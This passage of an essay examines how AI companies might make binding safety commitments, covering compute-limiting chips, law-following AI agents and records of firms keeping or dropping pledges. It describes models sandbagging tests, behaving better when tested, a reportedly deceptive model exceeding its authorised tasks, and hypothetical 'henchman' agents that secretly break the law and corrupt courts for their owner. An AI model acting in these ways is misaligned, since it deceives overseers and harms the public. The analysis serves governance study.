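### Chips that accept rules for a fixed term

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design that would make the irrevocable chip rules mentioned earlier possible. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor, which would inspect everything going in and out. The owner could load rules for a fixed period, such as a year, and the guarantee processor would stop any computation that broke them. It would also issue signed certificates, so a rival could confirm that the rules were in force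 without learning what the chips were doing.

The rule could be the promise to stop at a score of 60. The guarantee processors would require regular tests during training and block further training if the score reached 60. But a developer could train its model to do badly on the test, and no one yet knows how to detect this without exposing the developer's secrets.

A limit on the total computation used to train a model is easier to enforce, although total computation is a cruder measure of danger. Each guarantee processor would count its own chip's operations and attach the count to any data it sent to other chips. It would have to list each chip's count separately to avoid counting operations twice. For example, if one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. If the first chip added that incoming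 total to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000.

A developer might try to evade the limit by training a model up to it, taking the model off the chips and bringing it back disguised as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the chips could accept large amounts of data only if an auditor had examined it or had seen its hash at least three months earlier. Training a model with ten times the permitted computation would then take more than two years. A developer could also train several specialised models, each below the limit, and combine them. This usually works less well than training one large model, so the two firms could allow for it by setting the limit lower.

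Suppose two developers, each with 100,000 chips, agree to adopt the same limit. Neither wants to go first, because the other might then refuse. They could take turns, with the first locking 10,000 chips to the limit, the second checking the certificates and locking 10,000 of its own, and so on for ten rounds. If either backed out, the other would have at most 10,000 more chips locked than the one that backed out. Rivals could therefore start making the conditional promises described earlier without much trust.

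Another problem is that a developer might let its rule lapse on the last day of the term and start training immediately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore suggests renewing early. If both developers' rules run until 31 December, they could agree to renew them by 1 October for another year. If one fails to renew, the other has three months' warning and can let its own rule expire on the same day, so neither gets a head start.

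Whether they would keep renewing depends on how they compare racing with holding back. The same proposal includes a simple model of an agreement between countries. It suggests that the agreement would be stable if a country that left had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, racing carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning was less than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. A rough calculation puts these figures near the limit. If the balance is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, leaving is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. Companies might be less stable partners, because a company may value winning a market at many times its present profits.

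### What exists so far

Some parts of this system are already on sale, but nobody has built the whole.

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Attestation for AI chips | On sale, including for several linked chips |
| Enclosures that react when someone opens them | On sale for small security processors, but not for AI chips |
| Counters that record a chip's operations | On NVIDIA's H100 chips, but not secure against their owner |
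| A guarantee processor that measures power use | Prototype |
| A guarantee processor that controls all data going in and out | Design only |
| Rules for a fixed term that the owner cannot revoke | Design only |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that those most useful for verifying treaties were the least developed. Counting operations securely on the chip still needed research and had no working prototype. Ansari cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

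Adding the guarantee processor to existing machines would be quicker than redesigning the chips. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the component that connects each chip to the network, because much of the data already passes through it. They describe a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, far less than the $2 billion gain in the running example. But the developers or their suppliers would still have to cooperate to install the new parts.

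### Physical tampering

An owner has prolonged physical access to its chips. In 2025 researchers demonstrated two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets through a small device inserted between a computer's memory and its socket. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist attackers with physical access.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that computers in closely guarded data centres are safer from such attacks. But the guards work for the data centre's owner, so this helps a customer who fears outsiders, not a rival who fears the owner.

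A tamper-evident enclosure around a chip shows inspectors whether someone has opened it, like the seals used on nuclear material. A tamper-responsive enclosure also destroys the chip's secret keys if someone tampers with it, or permanently disables the chip, for instance with a surge of voltage. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures enough to verify what a developer has already done. Enforcing a promise about future conduct requires tamper-responsive ones, because a developer that no longer cared about being caught could break the seals.

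Tamper-responsive enclosures are hard to build for AI chips. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so cooling air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. Even the best existing enclosures probably could not keep out a determined government, although nobody outside secret programmes knows how much breaking them would cost.

The cost of breaking in may matter less than the chance of detection. Suppose a secret training run would earn a developer $2 billion and needs 10,000 chips, each in an enclosure that costs $20,000 to get past. Breaking in would cost $200 million, leaving a net gain of $1.8 billion. If the developer would lose $3 billion when caught, the break-in cost lowers the chance of detection needed to deter it only from 67% to 60%.

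Suppose inspectors examine 50 of the developer's 100,000 chips at random and recognise a broken enclosure only half the time. Since a tenth of the chips have broken enclosures, each examination has a 5% chance of exposing the breach. The chance that at least one examination exposes it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Ansari likewise argues for making tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of trying to make it impossible. Inspectors would still need to find any chips the developer never declared.

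### AI agents that break the law for their owner

A company can act only through its agents. Some human agents may refuse to break a company's promise or may report the breach, but AI agents doing the same work might do neither. Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the Windfall Clause, argues that this could make a company's promises worthless.

O'Keefe imagines two leading developers, X and Y, that consider sharing the profits from advanced AI and keeping to common safety standards to avoid a race. X worries that Y will build an agent whose goal is to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends it straight to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X could not easily claim its share even if it found out. The agent might also corrupt the courts, so that X could not win even with a good legal case. X does not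 sign the agreement because it expects this to happen.

By the same reasoning, most other ways of binding a company are weaker too. A charter depends on judges, a bond depends on whoever holds the money, and an audit depends on honest records. A capable agent willing to break the law could interfere with all of them, perhaps without Y's managers ordering it to.

*Law-Following AI* calls such agents "AI henchmen". A henchman is loyal to its owner and obeys the law only when that serves the owner, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. In effect, it breaks a promise whenever the gain exceeds the expected loss, as in the running example. Human employees make this calculation too, but many also respect the law for its own sake.

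The article proposes that AI agents should instead refuse to break the law for their owners, at least in government and other high-stakes settings. The law would impose duties directly on the agents without giving them rights. Developers would not have to translate each statute into computer code, because models can already read and reason about laws. The proposal gives priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic rules against injuring others, rather than requiring agents to obey every minor rule.

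That leaves a gap for X and Y, because breaking a contract is not usually a crime. An agent that obeyed criminal law might still advise Y to break the agreement and pay damages. O'Keefe proposes that X and Y instruct their agents to treat the agreement as binding on the agents themselves. They would also let a neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, examine their agents. Neither firm could use AI against the other in court unless both had equal access to it. If a term was ambiguous, the agents would follow the stricter reading. O'Keefe admits that the agreement would probably still have gaps.

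X also needs evidence of how Y's agents will behave. Suppose the inspector tests an agent in 1,000 varied situations and it never breaks the law. The inspector can then be 95% confident only that the agent would break the law in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. If it makes a million such decisions a year, it could still break the law up to about 3,000 times. The situation that matters most, a secret chance to make $2 billion, may not resemble anything in the test, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

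Y could also replace or retrain the agent after the inspection. Attestation could show that Y's computers were running exactly the version the inspector had examined, but not that this version was law-abiding. Until researchers can predict an agent's behaviour more reliably, X would be wise to limit what Y's agents can do, for example by requiring a person to approve large payments.

Checking that an agent obeys the law has an advantage over checking directly that it will not harm X, even if an inspector could do both. X and Y need not agree on what counts as harm, because legislators have written the rules and courts settle disputes about them. The advantage is smaller where few laws apply, as with decisions about when to stop training.

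### Commitments that nobody can undo

The stronger a commitment is, the more harm it can do if it is mistaken. For example, a training limit enforced by chips could stop a developer from building a larger model needed to defend hospitals against a new kind of cyberattack, or from using a safer training method that requires more computation. A company can ask a court to release it from an outdated contract, but it has no similar way to lift a limit enforced by a chip. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists rigid and mistaken commitments, along with threats and extortion, among the dangers of making it easier to commit.

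Fixed terms are one way to limit the risk that a binding rule becomes harmful. If a rule has a 10% chance each year of becoming harmful, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Developers that commit for one year at a time face a 10% chance in each term and can drop or improve the rule when the term ends. However, the rival then has a firm assurance for only one year.

The developers can also agree on exit conditions at the start. Petrie and Aarne describe chips that accept a change of rules only if enough named parties sign it. Suppose any two of three parties can lift the rule, and each independent party has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing. If all three are independent, the chance that at least two wrongly agree is about 3%. But if the developer is one of the three and always votes to lift the rule, it needs only one of the other two, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9², or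 19%. The charter promise in the running example failed once the chance of removal exceeded one sixth, or about 17%. Requiring all three signatures would reduce the chance from 19% to 1%, but one stubborn or unreachable party could then block a necessary change.

As with a bond, rivals should not hold all the keys to a promise that protects the public. A 30-day delay between signing and release would also give outsiders time to object, but could be too long in an emergency.

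As a further safeguard, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the chips always permit a basic set of activities, such as small computations or running models already known to be safe. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic model even if the parties failed to agree on new rules. But if someone found a dangerous loophole in these permissions, nobody could close it without the chip owners' cooperation.

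None of these measures removes the danger of threats. A developer could irrevocably instruct its AI agents to sell at a loss for a year in any market that a rival enters. If the rival learns of this in time, it may stay out, and the developer loses nothing. If the rival has already given its own agents the same instruction, both firms lose money for a year and neither can stop.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests keeping people involved in such decisions and limiting the power to commit. One such limit would be to let companies make only commitments not to do something. A chip rule that caps training is hard to use against others because it restrains only the chips' owner, whereas an AI agent with orders to retaliate can harm other people. But if one government or company controlled the keys, it could use even a chip rule against others by refusing to renew their permission to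 use their chips.

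## What AI companies did when their commitments became costly

AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023, long enough for researchers to compare some of those promises with what the companies did. Hardly any of the promises came with a bond, an independent examiner or a locked charter term, so the evidence is mostly about promises that a company could reinterpret or withdraw on its own.

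### Scorecards

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had kept its commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed in about 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

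The companies scored 52% on average in the latest published version, from October 2025, although another version gives 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did well where a promise suited their business. For example, all 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government.

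The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. One version also gives this average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right. If 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three criteria, the average could be at most 10/48, or about 21%.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a zero means they found no public evidence. A company may have good reason not to disclose details of its security. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with a child-safety organisation, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The scores are also not evidence of whether a company would have done the same things without promising them.

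At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below a threshold they had set. Twenty eventually signed. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, which takes little effort, but eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

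*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments in the frameworks companies did publish that were so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied every competitor's best practices would score 54% in the paper's evaluation, three times the median, so companies had room to improve without inventing new practices.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

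These scorecards show how much companies disclosed or wrote down, mostly when keeping a promise required little sacrifice. Individual cases show more clearly what companies did when the sacrifice became large.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined, but its staff generally expected them to require protection against thieves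 working for a state.

Little could have held Anthropic to the promise. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no outsider had a right to enforce it. A later version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold first without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

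Anthropic kept the promise while it was feasible. In May 2025 it could no longer show that the risk from its latest model was low, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof that the risk was high. These included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like this policy. Many teams had to cooperate on work that few would otherwise have prioritized.

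The next level looked much harder to meet. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against states in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Its new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy sets public goals, which Anthropic describes as nonbinding, and requires a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks competitors already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. But the board can change this rule too, and only has to consult the trust first.

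Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

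Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has done the same.

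Neither situation is likely in a close race. A competitor close behind would release Anthropic from the first promise, and a single careless or secretive competitor would release it from the second. If Anthropic had five competitors, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing strong evidence that its models were safe, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May. Frequent revisions may improve a policy, but they make it hard for a rival to count on any particular sentence remaining in it for two years.

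### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. OpenAI set no yearly schedule, published no accounts and had no outside auditor for the pledge, so only people inside the company could tell how much computing power the work received.

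Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and other former staff said it had never received the promised share. When US senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI replied that the pledge had always been meant for safety work across the company rather than for one team, and that it was fulfilling it.

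The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it also said the computing power was for aligning superintelligent AI, and "AI safety" is a much wider category that can include ordinary product work. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could have provided very little so far without breaking the literal promise.

Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, which corresponds to q in the running example, the chance that the company lawfully removes the promise first. OpenAI never withdrew its promise, but loose wording and private records left p, the chance that anyone detects a breach, close to zero. A rival would learn more from Anthropic's withdrawal, because the rival would at least know it could no longer rely on the promise.

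### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google published a set of AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed things Google would not build, including weapons and any surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. The main check on the company was its employees, who could embarrass it or leave but could not stop its managers from rewriting the list.

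Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together, including on national security. That is a reason to work with a democratic government's armed forces, but it does not explain why Google needed to drop the whole list instead of adding an exception.

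According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military use. Keeping such a ban put a company at a greater disadvantage as competitors began to take military work that few AI companies had previously wanted.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic continued to bar the armed forces from using its models to control weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Dario Amodei until the end of the week to remove the company's safeguards. If Amodei refused, Anthropic would lose a $200 million contract and be placed on what was in effect a government blacklist, according to *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026).

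Nobody outside Anthropic could have forced it to keep these limits, and the only pressure came from the customer, which wanted them removed. Anthropic refused, and the dispute went to court. A source told Duffy and Eadicicco that the company refused because it considered AI too unreliable to operate weapons and because no law yet covered the use of AI in mass surveillance.

Hegseth's ultimatum came a day before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear evidence that the two events were connected. Anthropic defended dropping the pause partly by arguing that less careful developers would go ahead anyway. A competitor could also have taken over the Pentagon's work, but Anthropic did not treat that as a reason to give in to the ultimatum.

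One explanation is that Anthropic had less to lose by keeping the limits than by pausing. The contract was worth a tenth of the $2 billion gain in the running example, whereas a pause lasting years could have ended Anthropic's position as a leading developer. But Anthropic also risked a blacklisting, which could have cost it far more than the contract. Another explanation is that the limits were easier to apply, because the company could tell whether a customer was asking it to support mass surveillance without relying on an uncertain test result.

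### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It had told the public that it tests models before release and holds back those that fall short. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could have enforced such a promise, but the company set the standards and ran the tests.

In late September OpenAI shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

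OpenAI gave up a flagship release when competition was fierce, which is better evidence of its commitment than a statement of good intentions. However, it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the gap lasted only weeks. OpenAI may also have had enough commercial reason to hold the model back even if it had promised nothing. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and after the Hugging Face incident in July it could have brought more lawsuits.

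### The case against rigid promises

Karnofsky argues that a rigid promise is useful only if the company can predict what the right action will be later. If it predicts badly, the promise makes the right action harder to take. Companies writing policies in 2023 did not know how they would measure dangerous abilities or which safeguards would work.

A bad promise can also distort a company's judgement. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models were below the higher thresholds, because a different finding would have required a pause. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. Suppose a safety team has an ambiguous test result. The team would find it easier to be cautious if reporting that the model has crossed a threshold meant spending $20 million on filters than if it meant forgoing $2 billion, even though the evidence about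 the model would be the same.

Promises can also distort priorities. To meet its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data could leave its network, so that a thief could not quickly copy a model. Karnofsky thinks this was probably worthwhile but worries that the company neglected many smaller, less exciting security improvements.

He proposes instead that companies set ambitious but achievable goals. He compares a company to a runner, who will finish a five-kilometre race faster by trying for a personal best than by trying for a world record. He argues that staff will work hard towards a public goal because missing it would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders. He admits that this incentive is weaker than a threat to stop training, and that nobody yet knows whether it will work as well.

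Karnofsky also thinks that rigid promises mainly bind companies that care about safety, because a company that made the promise for appearances will drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. If a careful company paused alone, he thinks, some of its competitors would see the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He says that an industry-wide pause was never a main goal of these policies and that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself.

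### The case for holding companies to them

Critics reply that people relied on that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic may have been right to change course and credits it for saying so before the promise applied. He still thinks it broke promises and should be trusted less, because companies and governments will now find it harder to make agreements with it.

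Mowshowitz also disputes that the old escape clause meant the change was small. The clause applied when another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, and Anthropic would add little to the danger. The new policy allows Anthropic to cross the threshold first in a close race, so the company may create a danger instead of responding to one a competitor has already created.

Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old policy because it was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it. But he thinks people should still hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its word. Otherwise, companies could gain benefits such as goodwill and recruits from a promise, then break it without consequences when it became hard to keep.

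A harsher criticism came the day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signers include the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts that cannot provide for every situation. They also include people who usually disagree about AI, such as the safety researcher Nate Soares and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster development.

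The statement's word "weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" is a poor description of the February change. Anthropic announced the change in a blog post and published the new text with a list of differences, and Karnofsky defended it at length. The statement's point about reputation is stronger. Investors and recruits who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause had no say when the company removed that promise.

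### How the arguments fit the cases

The costs of keeping each promise, and outsiders' ability to check it, varied widely.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Staff time and inconvenience to some customers | Partly, from a published report | Kept |
| Anthropic's pause | Possibly years of development | Partly | Withdrawn before it applied |
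| OpenAI's computing power | A fifth of what it had in July 2023 | No | Disputed |
| Google's ban on weapons | Military contracts | Partly | Withdrawn after almost seven years |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | A $200 million contract and a threatened blacklisting | The Pentagon could | Kept |
| OpenAI's release standards | A flagship release | Only from what OpenAI disclosed | Kept |

These cases attracted publicity, so they cannot show how often companies keep their word. Companies that quietly keep or break a promise rarely make the news.

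Anthropic met the demanding but achievable ASL-3 standard and withdrew the promise that might have delayed it by years. This fits Karnofsky's advice about setting goals. It also fits the critics' complaint, because the withdrawn promise was the one that mattered most to a rival deciding whether to hold back. An achievable goal may make a company safer, but it doesn't assure a rival that the company will stop.

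Anthropic's promise to pause was at best a weak self-binding commitment, because the company could withdraw it without facing a penalty or getting an outsider's consent. This partly supports the claim that a promise was never a commitment if it was dropped once it became hard to keep. However, the promise led Anthropic to build safeguards that it might not have built otherwise, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Karnofsky also says that changing the policy took about a year of effort. That year worked somewhat like a notice period, except that the public learned of the change only at the end.

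Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement is a good argument against letting a company decide whether its own promise applies, but a weaker one against making the promise. If an independent examiner judged the test, Anthropic's staff would be less able to avoid a pause by reading the results optimistically, although they could still argue with the examiner or withhold evidence. Anthropic's new policy moves in this direction by providing for outside reviewers who can publish their disagreements, but it requires them only for extremely capable models, and only if Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. Karnofsky explains that the company has little experience with such reviews and few suitable reviewers to choose from.

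An examiner would not remove the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic, so the promise also has to state what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had handled such cases by requiring evidence that a model was well below the threshold. That rule worked when the consequence was a set of filters, but if the consequence is a pause, it could stop a company for years because of a danger that may not exist. Requiring proof of danger before a pause might mean acting too late. A company could reduce this problem by scaling its response to the evidence, for example by first limiting who can use a model and stopping training only if later tests strengthen the case.

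Events in November are also relevant to Karnofsky's prediction that a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist". On 30 November Anthropic said it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and was holding back the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay (WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Within hours the leaders of OpenAI published their own proposals for limiting how far AI could surpass people (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

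This is some evidence that a company can slow down alone without looking foolish. But six weeks is far shorter than the pause Karnofsky had in mind, and the Hugging Face incident had made the public more receptive. The share price is also a poor guide, because Anthropic joined a major stock index that day and funds that track the index had to buy its shares. OpenAI responded with proposals rather than a delay of its own.

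The delay also supports Karnofsky because Anthropic slowed down nine months after it stopped promising to. However, Anthropic alone will decide when to resume. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original date and will not see when training starts, so they depend on Anthropic's word for both. The best evidence that the delay was real is the company's share prospectus, which disclosed in October that training would start more than a month late. A false statement there could have brought legal penalties.

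A company can avoid choosing between a rigid rule and full discretion by making a conditional promise. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows developers' safety commitments, suggests that companies making such promises explain what assurance they would accept from the others. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay are partly conditional, but the company has not specified what would count as "strong evidence" about a competitor. Karnofsky considers the promises mainly a signal of intentions, because Anthropic cannot see how capable its competitors' unreleased models are or how well those models are protected. If Anthropic named an examiner and a test whose results it would accept, a competitor would know how to make the promises take effect.
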